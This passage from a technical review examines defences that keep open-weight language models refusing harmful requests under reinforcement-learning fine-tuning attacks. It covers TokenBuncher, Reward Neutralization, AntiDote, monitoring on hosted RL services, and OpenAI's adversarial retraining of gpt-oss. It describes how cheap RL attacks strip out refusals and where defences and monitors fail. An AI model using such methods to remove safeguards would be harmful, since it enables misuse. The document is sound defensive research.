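For an open-weight model, protection also has to survive legitimate retraining. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the defended 3B model on two harmless mathematical tasks, one by supervised training and one by RL. It learned both tasks about as well as the undefended model did. They then attacked the retrained models with RL, and the harmful scores stayed between 0% and 0.64%. This is encouraging, but both tasks are far from harmful content. A customer who wants to improve how a model handles sensitive requests might find that RL hardly changes it, because the uniform answers that stop an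 attacker would also give the customer nothing to reinforce.

### Where the protection weakens

Feng and colleagues also varied the attack's sampling and training settings, and every harmful score stayed at or below about 3%. Attacks with queries from another data set also failed, as long as the queries were fairly similar to those in the defensive training.

Protection weakened when the attacker's queries differed strongly from the defender's:

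| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, before an attack | 7.75% | 5.75% |
| TokenBuncher, attacked with very different queries | 13.50% | 14.06% |
| The same, after adding such queries to the defence | 0.50% | 0.00% |

The defended model ended up roughly twice as harmful as the original model was before any attack, still far below the 45% and 79% that a standard RL attack achieved without a defence. But the usefulness rating on HarmBench rose to 5.32, so more than half of the answers must have given the attacker something. This rise is less alarming than it looks, because copyright requests raise the rating even for an undefended model, which averaged 4.20 before any attack.

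Feng and colleagues added a tenth of the unusual queries to the defender's data and trained for another 100 steps to repair the gap. This shows that wider coverage helps, but the added queries came from the same collection the attacker used. A real defender has to guess which unfamiliar kinds of query an attacker will choose, and can't repair copies of an open-weight model already downloaded. A stricter test would train the defender on several unusual kinds of query and attack with a different kind.

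TokenBuncher also needs a separate defence against supervised attacks, because these supply the answers to train on and can proceed even when the model's own answers never vary. Feng and colleagues therefore added part of SEAM's self-destructive training. In their tests of attacks that combined supervised and RL training, an attacker could regain a harmfulness score like that of an undefended model only if the model lost much of its mathematical ability. They acknowledge that such defences are imperfect and that an attacker could still get a harmful tone from a weakened model.

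It is less clear how long the protection lasts. Feng and colleagues aimed either to make an attack too slow for a realistic budget or to make the attack ruin the model. Their GRPO attacks on undefended models took less than two GPU hours each, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training, and the entropy bound gives no reason to expect TokenBuncher to be an exception. Harmfulness that stays flat during a short attack could still rise steeply later, because RL speeds up once the model starts to produce rewarded answers.

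Feng and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work. Anyone designing a defence for such models would have to decide whether to make the written reasoning uniform as well.

### Refusals that all earn the same reward

Reward Neutralization (May 2025) focuses on the attacker's scoring function. Cao gives the example of an undefended model under an RL attack. At first the model refused and scored 0. After ten steps it still refused but added some tips, and scored 2. By step 20 it complied in full and scored 9. A refusal with explanations or suggestions can therefore give an attacker the first small difference in score to build on.

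Cao also trains the model with GRPO to remove these differences. The defensive reward gives the highest score to a brief refusal with no further information. It penalises explanations, technical details and elaboration, even when the model refuses. Each category of harm needs its own training, with 60 to 80 prompts and at most 120 iterations.

Cao tested the defence on three models, using 20 prompts in each of two categories, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. None of the prompts had appeared in the defensive training. A scoring model rated answers from 0 to 10 for harmful content and technical detail.

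| Average rating | Before the attack | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 0.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, defended | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, undefended | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, defended | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, undefended | 0.3 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B, defended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The defended models never scored above 2.0, and the attack had no measurable effect on Ministral. However, Cao's summary that undefended models deteriorate to between 7 and 9 within 50 steps holds for only two of the three. Undefended Qwen had reached only 2.5 by step 50 and 7.9 at the end.

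Qwen's slower decline also makes the defence harder to judge, because the defended version's rating was still rising when the test stopped. Its final rating of 2.0 is close to the undefended version's at step 50, so the defence may have slowed the attack on this model by a factor of about four without stopping it. A longer run would show whether the rating levels off.

The ratings are hard to interpret because the attack trained the models on the same scores that Cao used to measure harm. One sample answer from an undefended model, taken late in an attack, is repetitive and barely coherent, so a high rating does not guarantee useful help. The defended model's answer to the same request is "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." This answer is useless to an attacker, but it is not a refusal, and it suggests that the attack had damaged the model's language, at least on harmful requests.

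Cao reports no test of the model's ordinary abilities before or after the attack, so readers can't tell whether the defended model is still useful for normal work, or whether an attacker would end up with a capable model that breaks down only on harmful requests. TokenBuncher provides much stronger evidence on this point and covers a wider range of harmful requests.

### Uniform answers or uniform rewards?

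TokenBuncher's entropy reward removes variety in the model's answers, while Reward Neutralization removes differences in the rewards those answers receive. Those differences depend on the attacker's scoring function, which the defender doesn't know.

Removing variety solves this problem in principle. Let $B$ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. The variance of the reward equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent answers. Two identical answers contribute nothing to that average, and two different ones contribute at most $B^2$. Together with the inequality from the proof of the entropy bound, this gives

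$$\operatorname{Var}[R]\le\frac{B^2}{2}\Big(1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2\Big)\le\frac{B^2}{2}\,H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of complete answers. If entropy is zero, the variance is zero for every scoring function an attacker could devise. The reverse doesn't hold, as three versions of the customer-service model show:

| The model's replies | Entropy | Do rewards vary if informal replies score 1 and formal ones 0? | Could they vary under another scoring function? |
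|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same formal reply | 0 | No | No |
| A hundred formal replies, all equally likely | 4.61 | No | Yes |
| One formal reply 98% of the time, one informal reply 2% | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, an attacker who rewards informality can't make progress. But the hundred replies would score differently under another scoring function, such as one that rewards friendlier wording. Cao's formal aim is to keep the expected reward low for *every* scoring function an attacker might use. No model with varied answers can guarantee this, because an attacker could always reward one of the existing refusals. Rewarding a refusal would do no harm in itself, but the possibility disproves the general claim.

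A low expected reward is also the wrong target. In the last row, the average reward is only 0.02, yet RL can gradually make the informal reply the usual one. Cao's training may well reduce the spread of rewards too, since short refusals leave little room for differences, but the formula doesn't require that.

The last row is also a reason for caution about TokenBuncher. Its entropy is low but not zero, so it is still vulnerable.

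In practice, the two defences probably lead to similar behaviour, because a model that always gives the same brief refusal has low entropy and earns a uniform reward. TokenBuncher can calculate its reward from the model's own probabilities, without a scoring model for refusals, but it relies on the model already refusing. Reward Neutralization specifies the target behaviour, which is safer if the model sometimes complies. However, someone who mentions self-harm needs more than a short refusal, and a reward that penalises elaboration would make the model less likely to suggest where to find help.

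Feng and colleagues did not include Reward Neutralization among the older defences they tested. A direct comparison would be straightforward, since both studies used a Qwen2.5 model and a Ministral model of similar sizes. It would need the same attack, the same independent judge, and tests of ability before and after.

### AntiDote and newer defences

Other recent defences simulate attacks more thoroughly, without targeting RL. In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2025) train a second network to attack the model while the model learns to resist. The attacking network reads the model's internal activity on a harmful prompt and produces a small set of extra weights that should make it comply. The model then trains with these extra weights in place, to minimise

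$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_{\text{adv}}(y_s\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{adv}}(y_h\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_s$ is a safe answer to prompt $x$, $y_h$ is a harmful one, $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ is the model with the extra weights added, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the model still favours the safe answer despite the extra weights. Training alternates between the attacker and the defender, so the simulated attack keeps adapting. A separate loss, calculated without the extra weights, preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

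Sanyal and colleagues' main test of harmful training used fine-tuning without RL. They trained ten models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on one part harmful data to four parts harmless data, and AntiDote lowered the average harmful score from 38.6% to 7.4%. They also tried 52 other attacks, many of them jailbreak prompts, but the main text mentions no RL attack among them. AntiDote's simulated attacker learns in the style of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), so it doesn't explore answers of its own as an RL attack does. These results therefore don't show whether AntiDote resists RL attacks.

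Some of the published figures for AntiDote are also inconsistent. The harmful score for the full method on Gemma-3-27B is 9.8% in the main results, 9.9% in one follow-up experiment and 5.1% in another. AntiDote differs from Booster, the best older defence, by similar amounts, so its lead over Booster is less certain than its large improvement over no defence.

In the same experiment, RepNoise lowered the average harmful score only from 38.6% to 37.9%. It also made almost no difference under Feng and colleagues' RL attacks. Its weakness in both settings suggests that its failure under RL needs no special explanation. The comparison is rough, because Sanyal and colleagues diluted the harmful data and mostly used other models, but the pattern was the same on a 7B Qwen2.5 model, one of the ten they tested.

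Three papers from 2026 address harmful fine-tuning in general. *Antibody* protects hosted services by making the model less sensitive to harmful examples before fine-tuning, then giving suspected harmful examples in the customer's data less weight during fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* proposes combining two kinds of simulated disturbance during safety training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* follows the same general strategy on a larger scale. Success against training on harmful examples would not show that any of these defences resists RL.

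*Safety Anchor* (2026) questions defences that restrict a model's internal changes, arguing that large models have so many redundant parameters that training can usually find another route to the harmful behaviour. Its defence acts at the unembedding layer, which converts the model's internal activity into scores for the next token. An RL attack is one such route, so developers should test defences of this kind against RL attacks before relying on them for open-weight models.

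## What can model developers and fine-tuning services do?

A hosted service can inspect a training run and test the finished model. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once the weights are public, so the main safeguard is deciding whether to release them.

| Stage | Developer of an open-weight model | Hosted fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone retrains the model | Filter the pre-training data, train the model to resist attacks, or decide against release | The same, with the option of improving the protection later |
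| Start of a training run | No control | Screen the prompts and examine the reward function |
| During the run | No control | Check the sampled answers and their scores, and stop the run |
| After the run | Legal terms only | Test the model, refuse to serve it, or suspend the customer |

The two settings overlap if a service lets customers download the models they have trained. The service's last chance to test such a model is just before the download.

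### Hosted reinforcement learning in late 2026

Feng and colleagues name three hosted services that offer reinforcement learning (RL): OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, Amazon Bedrock, and Tinker, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. All three let the customer decide what earns a reward.

OpenAI automatically screens the training and test data before the run, and afterwards tests the model in 13 safety categories, including instructions for illegal acts, self-harm and violence. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Customers can pause a run and use the intermediate model, but OpenAI screens that version for safety too.

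OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service supports only o4-mini, which OpenAI plans to shut down on October 23, 2026, along with its fine-tuned version. Unless OpenAI adds another model, the service will then have no model to train, although the wider fine-tuning platform stays open to active customers until January.

Bedrock, the AI platform of Amazon's cloud division AWS, first offered reinforcement fine-tuning for Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite model (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning*, 2025). For Nova models, the reward can come from the customer's own code or from a judge model hosted on Bedrock (AWS, *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*). For open-weight models, it comes from the customer's code (AWS, *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*). Because Bedrock has to execute reward functions, it needs more permissions than it does for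 ordinary fine-tuning (AWS, *Access and security for Amazon Nova models*). Customers can test the trained model in a playground before deploying it, and AWS keeps training data and custom models private.

Tinker leaves more of the work to the customer. The service manages the hardware while developers run the fine-tuning through simple Python calls, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit illegal uses and uses that promote violence or harm. They allow, but do not require, the company to monitor customers' activity by automated or manual review, and they allow it to suspend customers who break the rules. The company may also let customers download the weights of open models they have fine-tuned.

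Anyone can download the full weights of Thinking Machines Lab's own model, Inkling, or fine-tune it on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies in both cases. It bans uses such as help with mass-casualty weapons, and forbids users to disable or remove the model's built-in measures to produce prohibited content. These terms give the company grounds to act against a business that breaks them, but they can't stop someone from retraining a downloaded copy in private.

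### Using the scores to recognise an attack

Huang and colleagues' defence, Bait, examines the reward function, which is where an RL attack differs from safety training. In a simple version of the idea, the service would have a moderation model label each sampled answer as safe or unsafe, then compare the average advantages of the two groups:

$$\Delta=\bar{A}_{\text{unsafe}}-\bar{A}_{\text{safe}}$$

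Suppose the model writes three refusals and one harmful answer. If the customer rewards compliance, GRPO gives the harmful answer an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal −0.58, so $\Delta$ is +2.31. Rewarding refusals instead reverses the signs, so $\Delta$ is −2.31.

This comparison needs groups that contain both compliant answers and refusals. If the model complies 2% of the time and writes four answers to each prompt, about 39 of the first 500 groups would contain both, which is enough to show a consistent preference in the scores. The service can calculate this preference from the answers and scores alone, even if the customer computes the scores elsewhere.

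A positive $\Delta$ would justify further investigation rather than an automatic ban. For example, a hospital might reward a model for answering frank medical questions it used to refuse, and a strict moderation model could label some of those answers unsafe. The service would also need enough labelled answers to allow for the moderation model's mistakes.

### Testing the finished model

Testing the finished model measures its behaviour directly, so it applies regardless of the training method. It can also catch damage the customer did not intend.

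Because RL attacks spread across categories of harm, a thorough attack should be easy to detect. After Microsoft's single-prompt attack, GPT-OSS-20B complied with at least 60% of requests in every category of Sorry-Bench. Suppose a service asks 50 harmful questions per category and blocks a model that complies with more than five. A model with a 60% compliance rate would practically never pass, and the test would wrongly block a model with a 2% rate only about once in 2,000 runs. But a model with a 10% rate would pass 62% of the time, so detecting partial damage takes more questions.

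Microsoft advises every team that adapts a model to run safety evaluations alongside the usual capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues' RL attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely changed the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, so a team that tested only mathematics would not have detected the attack.

The same advice applies to teams with no harmful purpose, since Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary instructions could weaken refusals. These teams should run the same safety tests before and after training, to separate new damage from weaknesses the model already had. The tests should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

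### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

Developers often estimate the risk of an open-weight model from how often it refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this describes only the released version. NVIDIA, for example, lists a StrongREJECT score of 98.6% for Inkling. A high score is useful for judging how the model behaves when people use it unmodified, but it doesn't show what a retrained copy would do.

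OpenAI therefore attacked its own model before deciding whether to release it. The researchers used RL to remove refusals from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking competitions that require the model to find hidden text in vulnerable software.

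OpenAI compared the attacked gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. If the attacked gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below that level too.

In biology, much of the gain came from removing refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused. After training, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five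 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level competitions only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model never succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Supervised training and two ways of using extra attempts improved the results by at most four percentage points.

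After reducing gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The decision therefore relied on how much gpt-oss could do without refusals, rather than on its ability to resist an attack.

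The comparison with other open models was cautious, because OpenAI did not retrain those models and so probably underestimated their worst-case abilities. But the researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so the test may have understated what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome and carried out the training itself, although SecureBio provided an outside check on the trained models' abilities.

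Wallace and colleagues point out a further weakness of comparing each release with earlier ones, which is that small increases can add up. Suppose a developer accepts any model that scores no more than three points above the best existing open model. Ten releases could each add two points and pass, but together raise the best score by 20 points. A release test therefore also needs a fixed limit on a model's capabilities.

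Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their method, and outside researchers have applied a similar approach to open models that work with biological data such as genetic sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes BioRiskEval, a framework that fine-tunes these models to see whether they recover dangerous capabilities. The researchers found that fine-tuning could get round safeguards that rely on leaving dangerous data out of training, and they recommend several layers of protection. OpenAI's results also suggest caution about partial filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved some of gpt-oss's biological training data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction.

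### What a sound test of a defence includes

Testers should try both supervised and RL attacks on the same defended model, with an undefended copy as a control. They should also combine the two, since a short supervised attack can supply the varied answers that RL needs. Testers should give both kinds of attack the same amount of compute and report how the model's harmfulness changes as compute increases, because a single result at the end can't show whether a defence stops an attack or only slows it.

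The size of the delay matters because undefended models are cheap to attack. A defence that made Huang and colleagues' $20 attack through Tinker four times as expensive would raise the price to only $80. To exhaust a $1 million budget, it would have to multiply the cost by 50,000. No ordinary test can run that long, but claims about cost should be limited to the increase that was tested. If an attack still fails after ten times the computing that defeats the undefended model, the result supports a claim of a tenfold delay.

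Testers also need to measure the model's ability after the defence is applied, after harmless fine-tuning, and after an attack. The first two measurements show whether the model is still useful to honest customers, and the third shows how capable an attacker's model would be.

The attack should use kinds of harmful request that the defence never saw in training. TokenBuncher's protection was weaker against such requests. Ideally, someone other than the developer would choose the requests and keep them secret until the defence was finished. OpenAI did something similar for one of its biology tests. It asked experts to write questions about protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, so a model could not get the answers from memorised text or a web search.

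Independent testers should also choose the attack, because developers can overlook attacks they did not have in mind when they designed the defence. The testers should know how the defence works, because attackers will eventually find out. They should repeat each attack several times and report the most harmful result as well as the average, since a real attacker can keep only the best attempt. A judge that played no part in the defence or the attack should score the answers.

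### Should developers rely on built-in resistance?

The question is more pressing because open models can follow closed ones quickly. The attacked gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests in August 2025. The version of o3 that OpenAI lists for developers dates from April 2025, so the gap by this measure was about four months, though o3 was still ahead on most of OpenAI's own tests.

If open models quickly catch up with closed ones, there is more reason to build resistance into the weights. Filters around an open model offer little protection because users can switch them off, whereas resistance in the weights is part of every copy. If a dangerous ability appears first in closed models and four months later in open ones, society has those four months to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. A defence that held for another four months would double that time. It would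 also keep the ability from people who lack the skill or money to break the defence.

However, once one attacker breaks a defence and publishes the resulting model, less skilled attackers can use it too. Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have "uncensored" versions that anyone can download. If a thousand people attacked a defended model independently, each with a 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. A defence therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share a broken copy, even if that person uses a method nobody has invented yet.

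Making one open model resistant achieves little if attackers can switch to an equally capable model that has no resistance, so the value of a defence depends partly on what other developers do. There is also a risk that a developer who trusts a defence will release a model it would otherwise have kept closed.

On present evidence, developers should decide whether to release a model as if its refusals were already gone, and treat built-in resistance as something that might delay an attacker. This will become harder as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. They call for new methods that prevent users from training models for certain tasks, and for investment in society's ability to withstand biological and cyber threats. If a model would be too dangerous without its refusals, only built-in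 resistance could justify releasing it, and the defences published so far have not passed tests demanding enough to support that.
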